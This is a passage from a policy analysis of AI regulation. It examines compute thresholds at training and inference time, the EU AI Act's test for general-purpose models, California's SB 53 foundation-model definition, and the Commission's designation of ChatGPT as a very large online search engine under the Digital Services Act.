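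With a cut-off of 33, the rule would cover a model at a laboratory that pays for long reasoning, but not the same model on the tenants' website, where answers are short. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises this problem with any such revision, since whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how people use it. A developer could not work out the model's score before training, and being able to do so is the main attraction of a compute threshold. The evidence needed to set the score's weights is also unsettled, and the weights would probably differ between tasks.

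### Tools, scaffolding and routing

A model that can only write text might explain how to look for a flaw in a web server. If an engineer adds scaffolding that connects the model to a command line in a loop, it can try an attack, read the error message and try something else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and that their capabilities and risks increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run them.

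Heim and Koessler define a model as the weights and source code, and a system as everything beyond that, including calls to other models. They argue that lawmakers should set the compute threshold based on finished systems such as ChatGPT, and could lower it by a factor of about ten to allow for later improvements. That margin can cover general improvements in scaffolding, but it helps much less when someone builds software to make a modest model very good at one dangerous task. For harms that depend on the application, Heim and Koessler want rules that don't refer to compute at all.

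Routing causes a different problem, because a service that uses several models has no single training total. A chatbot might send 90% of requests to a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, 9% to one trained with 2 × 10^25, and the hardest 1% to one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The average training compute, weighted by traffic, is 6.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold, but the sum is 1.74 × 10^26, which is above the American one.

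The largest total for any single model is the most sensible of these figures, since anyone with a hard enough question reaches the largest model. Existing laws produce much the same result by testing each model separately. Separate tests don't account for what the models achieve together, for example when one drafts an answer and two others check it. If the three models come from different developers, each developer is responsible for at most its own model.

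Something similar can happen inside one model. A "mixture-of-experts" model has a built-in router that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Ansari's earlier paper on hardware raises the question of which compute should count in such designs.

### What the rules require at run time

Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares three threshold regimes: the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. None of them covers inference, and only the EU's is in force. The survey leaves out California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, but the three US states' definition of a frontier model also refers only to training.

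Under every regime in the survey, a host can give a model more computing time to produce an answer without bringing the model into scope or adding to its provider's duties. Existing duties can still cover a model in use. Once a model is in the EU's systemic-risk class, for example, its provider must report serious incidents, which can happen only when the model is running or when someone steals it.

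Ansari calls compute thresholds a "useful pre-screen" for models at the training stage, necessary but not sufficient. He also reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that 15 could build on technology that commercial providers already have in production. That rating covers only the availability of the technology, and the methods vary a good deal in whether they would satisfy a regulator.

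### The debate since 2024

Hooker's point about inference has held up best. In 2024 she listed inference among several things that training compute leaves out, and by 2026 it had become central to the case against relying on thresholds alone. Heim and Koessler foresaw that the main training run might come to matter less, but they expected any such shift to be gradual.

They also advised lawmakers to count only that main run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU and the American states count later training too. That now looks like the better choice, because reinforcement learning is the dominant way to make models benefit from longer reasoning, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*.

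Hooker also complained that the laws didn't say how to count operations. The European Commission's guidelines have since answered much of that complaint, but the state laws have not. She also objected that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule addressed imagined future risks and ignored present ones. Models have since passed that threshold, and the worry now is that too many will. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also growing.

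Hooker proposed a threshold that would be reset each year to a percentile of the models released, alongside an index of several risk measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, also recommends thresholds that change over time. No law in force has adopted one. A percentile would keep the threshold near the frontier, but unless the law used the previous year's figures, a developer starting a long training run could not know what the threshold would be when the run ended.

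Supporters of training-compute thresholds acknowledge significant limits. LawAI, a legal research institute, said in its input to the California report that threshold values based on training compute may become obsolete and will probably need updating. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats training compute as a way to identify models that warrant attention and, by Ansari's account, accepts that capability evaluations and monitoring after release are also needed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, works out how to define and update the EU's threshold. Ansari describes it as the most detailed defence of the regime and reports that it leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem.

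The part of Heim and Koessler's position that still holds is that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. By that principle, training compute alone could justify requiring a notice or a safety evaluation, but not a licence.

### Limits on operations per second

Some proposals cover run-time compute by setting a threshold in operations per second (FLOP/s). A model with 50 billion active parameters needs two operations per parameter, or about 10^11 in total, to generate a token. At 100 tokens a second, one user takes up 10^13 FLOP/s, so a threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to 100,000 simultaneous users. If the rule counts the chips' peak speed and the chips reach only 40% of it, the threshold corresponds to 40,000 users.

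A measurement of the whole service could be the same whether 100,000 tenants are using it for separate complaints about boilers or one customer is running 100,000 copies of the model on a single problem. The second arrangement is far more capable, but a threshold based on that measurement would not distinguish it from the first.

A weak model with a billion active parameters would reach the threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with five million users. A team of 1,000 cooperating copies of the larger model would use only 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the threshold, but might be able to do much more harm. For an ordinary chatbot, the figure mostly reflects how many people are using it, scaled by the size of the model, so it falls at night.

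*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a compute threshold, and three of those four regulate computing speed. The thresholds below differ by a factor of several thousand and count different things. The last column assumes the model with 50 billion active parameters and chips running at full speed.

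| Proposal | Line | What it counts | Simultaneous users at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: monitoring | 16 H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Groups of chips | 1,600 |
| ControlAI: licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | Cloud providers and data centres | 10,000 |
| Keep the Future Human: reporting | 10^18 FLOP/s | Models in operation | 100,000 |
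| Keep the Future Human: remote permission to compute | 10^18 FLOP/s | Clusters with fast connections between chips | 100,000 |
| Keep the Future Human: ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | "Any model" | 10 million |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest threshold. It aims to restrict the scale of training, and it counts chips because inspectors can find and watch them. Sixteen H100s at full speed could perform, in about a week, 10^22 operations, the total above which the agreement would monitor training. For the purpose of restricting training, it doesn't matter whether those chips are currently answering tenants' questions.

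*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a compute licence for the facility, a separate licence to train a model above 10^25 operations, and a third for applications built on a licensed model. A data centre of about 100 H100s would need the compute licence even if it ran only weak models. The owner of the tenants' website would need an application licence if the model behind it was licensed, although approval would be automatic if the application added no significant capability.

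Of these proposals, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) is the most serious attempt to measure AI itself, but its definition of what to measure is the least settled. Aguirre would cap both total compute and computing speed to prevent the development of superintelligence. His chapter on the caps applies them to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)", but elsewhere the limit applies to "AI model outputs", to a cluster or to any model.

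The appendixes define the "inference compute rate" as the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For a tenant's letter, the rate is 10^13 FLOP/s no matter how many other people are using the service, because their requests don't affect the letter. For a network running at a steady rate, the appendixes approximate the inference compute rate as the total speed of the cluster. On a cluster with 100,000 users, the approximation gives 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times the rate under the definition. On a popular service, whether the company must report depends on which of the two is used.

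The definition tests capability better than the cluster's speed does. To reach 10^18 FLOP/s on one task, a system would have to produce roughly ten million tokens a second towards it, for instance through a huge team of agents that share their results. But the cluster's speed is much easier to check, since an inspector can count chips, whereas seeing which computations affected which answer would require detailed records. The definition also misses a system that works slowly for a long time, so Aguirre pairs it with a limit on total computation.

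Aguirre's hardware threshold seems meant to identify clusters that could complete a reportable training run in about four months, whatever they are used for now. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations, the total at which he would require reports on training. His two caps, 10^20 FLOP/s and 10^27 operations, imply the same period. As chips improve, the threshold will cover smaller clusters. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 H100s reach 10^18 FLOP/s when running a model, compared with only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so a host could come into scope by replacing its chips while its model and users stayed the same.

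## When a model counts as general-purpose

The EU AI Act's basic duties apply to the provider of every "general-purpose AI model". The provider must write documentation for the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Compute is used only to determine which of these models face the strictest duties. The 10^25 presumption doesn't cover other models, so a model that does a single job stays outside the systemic-risk rules however much compute its training took.

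### The wording of Article 3(63)

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, without human labels. This training is a typical case rather than a requirement, because the definition introduces it with the words "including where".

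The Act does not define "significant generality". *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains it as meaning that people can use these models for various purposes, which adds little to the Act's wording about tasks. Recital 98 is more concrete. It says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general and as competent at a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify how much data is needed.

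A general-purpose model must perform its tasks "competently", but nobody has said how well that is. The requirement matters in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained to make sound effects that can also produce speech. The speech is poor and becomes incoherent within a short conversation, so the Commission doesn't treat the model as able to do the many tasks that speech makes possible. Presumably a model that does a hundred things badly would also fall outside the definition.

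The requirement about downstream systems excludes very little, because it concerns what other companies could do with the model, whether or not any of them has done it. A transcription model would meet it, since it could be built into phones, courtroom systems and subtitling software. The article applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a company that offers its model only inside its own app would have a weak argument that nobody can integrate it.

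The research exclusion ends when the model reaches the market. Under the Act, this includes any supply for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free, so a free public preview through an API would normally end the exclusion. A prototype that only the developer's own researchers use is excluded.

### The Commission's shortcut

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act calls for a definition based on "key functional characteristics", above all generality. Companies need to know whether they have to comply, but the European Commission concluded that it could not write a precise list of tasks for them to check their models against. Its guidelines of July 2025 instead use an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code), speech, or images or video from text.

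The Commission singles out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

The threshold is 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, and a modest-sized company can reach it. That much computation takes about 56,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, which costs roughly $112,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

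The two thresholds also differ in which compute is counted. For the general-purpose threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The counted compute for the student model in the earlier distillation example would therefore be less than half the threshold, regardless of what the model had learned from its teacher.

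A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or can't do a wide range of tasks. But a model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general and can do a wide range of tasks.

### Why the threshold rose from 10^22

The Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) explained that the figure was meant to quantify recital 98's "large amount of data". Officials estimated the compute used to train each of four widely used models with about a billion parameters or somewhat more. The estimates ran from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and three of the four were below 10^23.

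The Commission explained in a July footnote that it had moved the threshold because the models below 10^23 were poor examples of what the Act should cover. Academic groups and other non-commercial organisations had trained them purely for research. Only one of the eight models on the new list is below 10^23.

The compute criterion and recital 98 can give different results. One of the Commission's compute examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the compute threshold but looks general-purpose under the recital, unless its 3.3 trillion training tokens are not a large amount of data. Another model on the list, with 600 million parameters, is too small for the recital but exceeds the threshold. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

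Models of the same size can also take very different amounts of compute to train. A billion-parameter language model in the April paper took 3 × 10^21 FLOP, while another in the July list took 6.5 × 10^23, more than 200 times as much. If developers keep training small models for longer, 10^23 FLOP will correspond to smaller and smaller models.

The Commission changed the threshold's status as well as the number. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft called it a "rebuttable presumption" and the final text an "indicative criterion". The practical difference may be small, because in both versions evidence about the model's actual tasks can override the compute figure, and a court would apply Article 3(63) itself rather than the guidelines. The April paper also considered using benchmarks to measure how many tasks a model can do, but officials judged them "too immature" for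 reliable classification. In July the Commission left open using them later.

The European Commission formally enacted its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in November 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025). As of late April 2026, the Commission's page for them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, listed no revised version. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also released answers on how it interprets the terms, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. CADE adds that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office may therefore resolve some borderline cases in private discussions.

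### The Commission's own examples

The July guidelines give ten examples, one in scope and nine out. Most of the nine are out of scope only if the model isn't good at anything beyond the task described.

| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of it | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
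| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generates speech from text | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |
| Generates music from text prompts, including lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
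| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |

In six of the ten examples, the criterion gives a different classification from the one the model's actual range of tasks would support. The Commission probably chose these examples because they are difficult, so six in ten is not a reliable estimate of how often the criterion errs in general. But the six cases show that compute and type of output aren't enough on their own to determine whether a model is general-purpose.

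Two of the six examples are odd because the criterion covers models that make images from text, while a model that sharpens a photograph takes an image as its input. The April draft covered any model that could generate "text and/or images", so the July examples on images look like leftovers from that wording, though the models are out of scope either way.

In all six errors, the criterion includes a model that it should leave out. The Commission also allows for a general-purpose model that fails the criterion, but the July text gives no example. The April draft gave one, a model trained only on speech that could perform about as wide a range of tasks as text models. It failed the draft's criterion because it generated neither text nor images, but it would have counted as general-purpose on the basis of benchmarks. In July the Commission added speech to the criterion, which resolved that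 case, but the developer of a small, capable model now has no example to compare it with.

### What counts as one task

Article 3(63) depends on how many tasks a model can do, but neither the Act nor the guidelines contain a method for counting them.

If officials defined a task as converting one kind of input to one kind of output, transcription would be a single task (speech to text), but so would nearly everything a chatbot does (text to text). Counting users' purposes has the opposite problem, because even a transcription model would then have a wide range. People transcribe speech to make court records, subtitles, medical notes and minutes.

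The Commission's results fit better with a test of whether a user can give the model a new kind of job by describing it. A chatbot can write a letter about a boiler, check the sums in a gas bill and explain a clause in a lease, whereas a transcription model does the same thing to any audio it is given. The Commission doesn't put its test this way, but its reason for singling out language is close to it.

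Image generators don't fit even this account very well, since they only produce pictures. The Commission still considers that they may be general-purpose, because varied pictures can serve distinct tasks. A music generator can turn text into a jingle, a lullaby or a film score, which seems about as varied, but the Commission treats these as one narrow set of tasks and gives no reason for the difference. Recital 99 of the EU AI Act lists audio alongside text, images and video as content that models can generate flexibly.

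Coding models are even harder to classify. In its April draft, the Commission gave a model trained only on code, with 10^23 FLOP, as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose because coding is a narrow set of tasks. A programmer might object that designing a database, finding a security flaw and translating a program into another language are quite different jobs. The July text omits the example. Code now counts as text, so a large coding model meets the criterion, but it is still unclear whether coding alone is a wide range of tasks.

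### California's "foundation model"

California's SB 53 also includes a test of generality in its definition of a foundation model, which DLA Piper (2025) divides into three parts. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the statute's phrase as "a wide range of distinctive tasks", which is almost exactly the wording of the EU's recital 98.

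Despite the similar phrase, the EU's definition depends on what the model can competently do, while California's depends partly on the developer's data and aims and partly on what the model could be adapted to do. California's "adaptable" is looser than the EU's "capable", since a model that can't yet draft a contract might learn to after a little fine-tuning. But "designed for generality" is stricter, at least for a developer that set out to build a narrow model and got a general one. That developer could argue that it never designed the model for general output, whereas its intentions make no difference under the EU's Article 3(63).

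Generality also matters more in the EU than in California. The EU imposes specific duties on general-purpose models, while California considers generality only for models that have passed 10^26 operations, a thousand times the EU's general-purpose threshold. Few developers would use that much compute on a single-purpose model, so California's generality requirement will seldom determine whether a model is covered.

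### Four difficult models

The coding, transcription and protein models below and their compute figures are invented. The small language model has the same size and training compute as the 3.8-billion-parameter model on the Commission's list, and we assume it is versatile.

| Model | Training compute | EU criterion | Range of tasks | SB 53's words on generality | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
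| Speech transcription in 90 languages | 10^24 | Met | Narrow | Probably not met | No |
| Coding model that also converses | 2 × 10^26 | Met | Wide, if it converses competently | Arguable | Yes |
| Protein model | 10^24 | Not met | Unclear | Probably not met | No |
| Small, versatile language model | 7.5 × 10^22 | Not met | Wide | Met | No |

A transcription model falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models as long as transcription is all it does well. Supporting ninety languages probably doesn't change that, since the task is the same in each. If the developer also trains it to summarise a meeting, list the decisions and answer questions about them, it begins to look like a language model that accepts audio, and the exception for narrow models no longer applies.

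The coding model is the only one of the four that SB 53 could cover. Its developer might say that it designed the model for programming and that conversation is just the way programmers give instructions. That is hard to believe if the model can also discuss a tenancy dispute or plan a holiday, and those abilities make it easy to show that the model is "adaptable to a wide range" of tasks. In the EU, the model's classification depends on how well it handles those other conversations, not on the developer's account of its design.

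A protein model probably does not meet the Commission's criterion, even if it writes its results as strings of letters that each stand for an amino acid. The Commission's reasons for including text concern communication and reasoning, and its closest example, a model of physical systems, does not meet the criterion. The exception for models with an unusually wide range would probably not apply either. A biochemist could list several distinct tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, designing an enzyme and estimating the effect of a mutation, but an official may see them all as one task, protein modelling.

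Safety rules that cover only general-purpose models can miss dangerous specialized ones. A protein model might help someone design a toxin, but the European Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model, because that class contains only general-purpose models. SB 53 has the same gap, since a protein model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still have to qualify as a foundation model to be covered.

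The small language model can write, translate, summarise and answer questions, so it fits the words of Article 3(63), and the Commission's exception would make it general-purpose even though its training compute is below 10^23. It may go unnoticed, though, because only developers of systemic-risk models have to notify the Commission under Article 52, and a developer that finds its compute is below the threshold will probably check no further. The consequences are mild as long as the duties are documentation and a copyright policy. If a licence depended on the same criterion, companies would have a strong reason to build capable models just under the threshold.

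### The weights and the service

Article 3(63) applies to models, which Recital 97 distinguishes from AI systems. A system also needs other components, such as a user interface. The owner of the tenants' website has instructed the model to write letters to landlords and refuse everything else, so the service does only one thing. The underlying model is still as general as before, and its provider's duties don't change. That seems right for a hosted service, because anyone who controls the instructions can remove the restriction in a minute.

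A hosted service can perform a wide range of tasks without using a general-purpose model. For example, a company could host a media studio that transcribes interviews, reads scripts aloud, sharpens photographs and composes music, using a separate model for each task. Each model matches one of the Commission's examples of out-of-scope models. If the company trained a single network to do all four tasks, that network might well be a general-purpose model, although customers would notice no difference.

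A model's weights don't fully determine what it is "capable of". A model fresh from its first large training run mostly continues whatever text it gets, and it reliably answers questions only with fine-tuning or careful prompting. A model with a calculator and a web browser can do tasks it fails at without them. The Commission hasn't said which aids to allow when it judges a model's range of tasks. But it advises providers who contest a systemic-risk classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use, so it evidently thinks tools can affect capability.

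A model's history matters too, because the Commission treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model. Suppose a company releases a general language model and then turns a copy into a transcription tool that has lost most of its other abilities. On a literal reading, the tool is still a version of the general-purpose model, while an identical tool trained from scratch would be out of scope. The April draft partly addressed this by treating a modification that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP as a distinct model, so officials could have judged a tool modified that heavily by its own range of tasks. The Commission dropped that rule in July.

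## Tests of resemblance: ChatGPT as a search engine

A resemblance test compares the service people use with a kind of service the law already covers, whereas generality is a property of the model. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission applied such a test to ChatGPT and designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, no AI chatbot had received that label before. EU legislators finished the DSA in the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

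The European Commission's public reasoning consists of two sentences in its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission says that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine.

### The definition, element by element

Article 3(j) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines an online search engine by several elements, all of which a service must meet. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web before answering and sometimes answers from its weights alone, so the table tests the two modes separately.

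| Element of Article 3(j) | ChatGPT with web search | ChatGPT without web search |
|---|---|---|
| It is an "intermediary service" | Disputed | Disputed |
| Users enter queries in order to search | Met | Doubtful |
| The search covers "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language | Met | Not met on an ordinary reading |
| The query can be on any subject, as a keyword, phrase, voice request or other input | Met | Met |
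| The service returns results "in any format" that contains the information | Met, if a written answer is a result | Met, on the same condition |

The words "in principle" matter because ChatGPT can't reach every website. It relies on outside search providers and on content from partners, and publishers can keep their pages out of its results. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that publishers can also keep their pages out of Google, which by one estimate indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. No search engine would meet the definition if such gaps disqualified it. The tenants' website from the earlier example would not meet it, because its chatbot searches only a database of housing law and answers only questions about housing.

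Recital 119 of the AI Act, a later EU law, supports the Commission on the first mode. Under the recital, a chatbot may be an online search engine, but only "to the extent that" it searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and writes a single answer.

Lorente and Gardhouse would include the second mode as well. Training compresses text from much of the internet into the model's weights, and they argue that retrieving facts from those weights serves the same purpose as looking them up in an index. This stretches the definition a long way, because a user who asks a model without web access is searching an imprecise record of what some websites contained when the developer collected the data, rather than the websites themselves. By the same logic, an encyclopedia whose editors worked from the web would be close to a search engine. The Commission did not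 need this argument, because it could point to ChatGPT's web searches.

"Intermediary service" is the hardest element. The DSA covers three kinds: services that merely transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store users' information at their request. It does not specify which kind a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse choose hosting because ChatGPT keeps its users' prompts and past conversations. They also cite an objection by Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the model, not the user, produces the text, so the provider does much more than a neutral host. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that prompts still come from users. That may satisfy the definition, but many of the risks that worry the Commission come from the answers. The press release does not discuss this point.

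### The 45 million line

All online search engines have some duties under the DSA. Heavier duties apply once the Commission designates a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Providers publish their own user counts every six months.

OpenAI first reported 120.4 million users for ChatGPT search, covering the six months to September 2025. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission relied on the next figure, 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, which placed ChatGPT between Google Search (364 million) and Microsoft's Bing (119 million). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

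OpenAI's first published count was already more than two and a half times the threshold, but the Commission didn't designate ChatGPT until about ten months later. It spent that time deciding whether ChatGPT was a search engine. In October 2025 a spokesman said that language models could fall under the DSA but that officials had to analyse this on a "case-by-case basis", GDN Online reported. In February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that she hoped to finish the assessment by the end of March. The Commission was still assessing the classification in late April, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

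All three of OpenAI's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT without its search function. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, when publishing the first figure, stressed that it did not represent "ChatGPT use as a whole". Article 3(q) of the DSA counts people who submit a query and see indexed information in response. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, partly because the software itself determines when to search. The choice of method made no difference for ChatGPT, but a hypothetical chatbot with 70 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom receive an answer based on a web search, would be below the threshold on OpenAI's method and well above it on Lorente and Gardhouse's. OpenAI's method would also let the provider lower its count by making the chatbot search less often.

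A court case about Stripchat, an adult video site, shows how much the counting method can affect the user count. Its provider, Technius, reported about 31 million users after removing duplicate visitors and then deducting 49% for people who left after viewing one page. The Commission rejected the second deduction because the visitor figure already excluded most of them, and arrived at about 62 million. Technius later recalculated and got about 37 million.

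The EU's General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that EU law doesn't prescribe a method for counting users, and that the Commission may reject a provider's figure if it gives adequate reasons. The court also let the Commission rely on the information it had at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*. As with training compute, the provider supplies the number that is compared with an exact cut-off.

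User numbers can also fall, unlike a model's training compute. The Commission can withdraw a designation after a service has had fewer than 45 million users for a year, and it ended Stripchat's in May 2025. A chatbot below that threshold avoids the heavier duties, however closely it resembles a search engine. Anthropic, which runs the chatbot Claude, reported that its EU users were "well below" the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

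### The argument over a functional reading

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation in February, six months before the Commission's decision. Its main argument rests on the text of Article 3(j), which requires results "in any format" and doesn't mention links or lists. It adds that the Commission had already put substance over form in another DSA case, when it fined the social network X in December 2025. It also appeals to the law's purpose, since people now get from chatbots much of what they used to get from search engines. It cites an estimate that chatbot users click through to sources at a rate 95.7% lower than users of traditional search.

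The textual argument is the best of these. The decision about X is only a loose precedent because it concerned which company counts as a "provider". No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when the article appeared. The appeal to purpose is partly circular. Verfassungsblog treats systemic risk as a condition of designation, but the Commission designated ChatGPT because of its type and number of users. Assessing systemic risks is a duty that follows designation, and a service can pose risks to millions of people without being a search engine.

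Opponents can point out that most conversations with ChatGPT probably involve no search. Someone who asks it to shorten a letter, correct a spreadsheet formula or talk through a bad day isn't looking for a website. Even supporters of the designation accept much of this. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had proposed the search-engine route three years earlier, call the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users and doubt that most people experience the product through search. Lorente and Gardhouse claim that ChatGPT searches for 46% of its queries, which would still leave more than half without a search. The source they list is a Forbes article about company culture, so the figure needs better support.

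The wording of the DSA weakens this objection. The Act's definition of an online platform excludes services that publish users' content only as a minor, inseparable feature of another service. Article 3(j) has no such exception for search, and it doesn't require search to make up a minimum share of a service's use. Read literally, it could even cover an email program with a built-in assistant that occasionally searches the web.

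ChatGPT writes its own text instead of listing pages by other people that readers can compare, and that text may blend several sources and include a mistake that appears in none of them. This is another objection to classing it as a search engine. But Google and Bing now also put generated summaries in their results, so a definition that excludes written answers would exclude part of Google Search too.

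On balance, the DSA's text supports the Commission's position whenever ChatGPT searches the web. The objection about authorship still matters for another part of the DSA, which protects intermediaries from liability for content supplied by others. Lorente and Gardhouse leave open whether that protection makes sense for a system that writes its own output.

### What happens to the chat function

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", meaning a product that both chats and searches, although the user count covered only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not separate the two functions. They compare it with the decision on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. Similarly, the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, its broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users. These precedents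 show that one function can bring a product into the top tier, but they also suggest that the duties may not extend to the rest of the product.

OpenAI now has to assess its service's effects on minors and on mental well-being. If the designation covers only search, the company could leave out of the assessment any conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search, such as those of a lonely teenager who talks to it every evening.

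Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way to include them, because Article 34(1) requires a provider to assess its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one. In its press release, the Commission claims investigative powers over "any related system", but adds "where applicable". If that argument fails, OpenAI would still have to examine how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources. That would cover much of the model's behaviour in search, but it is hard to see how it would cover the teenager's conversations.

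Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" in another sense, for a service that is part search engine and part online platform. Paying users can build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for anyone with an account, much as people post content on a platform. Ordinary chats do not qualify, because they are private unless the user shares a link. The number of custom GPT users in the EU is unknown, and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

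### A chatbot inside a social network

Before the designation, a Commission source compared ChatGPT with a search engine because it can send users to a website if they ask. The source told Stieffatre that "the conclusion would have been different" if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*).

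The likely reason is that X is already a designated platform, so its duties extend to the features it adds. The Commission can act without first deciding what Grok resembles, and it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026. Other designated companies also cover generative AI in their yearly risk reports. In its latest report, Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

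The same model could therefore be treated in three different ways, although its effect on a lonely teenager would be much the same in each case. As a separate app with web search and 60 million EU users, it could be a very large search engine. Inside X, it would be one feature of a very large platform. As a separate app without web search, it might fall into neither category, even with 200 million users.

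### Duties written for another kind of service

A service that passes a resemblance test takes on the duties of the older kind of service it resembles, whether or not they suit it. Some of these duties suit ChatGPT well. OpenAI began showing advertisements in the European version of ChatGPT in August 2026, so a public archive of advertisements is as useful there as it is for Google. Yearly independent audits also make sense for a service of ChatGPT's size.

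Other duties are harder to transfer. A search engine has to disclose what determines its ranking, but a paragraph written from six sources doesn't rank them. Researchers get access to data that are public on the service's interface, which is of little use when most conversations are private, although vetted researchers can request more. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a reprint of an analysis by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto those of the AI Act, which still apply to the underlying model. Verfassungsblog cites estimates that meeting the DSA's duties costs one large platform from $150 million to €260 million a year.

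Applying the search-engine rules to ChatGPT could also leave gaps. Legislators wrote those rules for services that find and rank information. A chatbot that can also run programs or buy things for its user can cause harm that no search engine could. The DSA's broad headings, such as public security, may cover some of that harm, but the law contains no duty designed for it.

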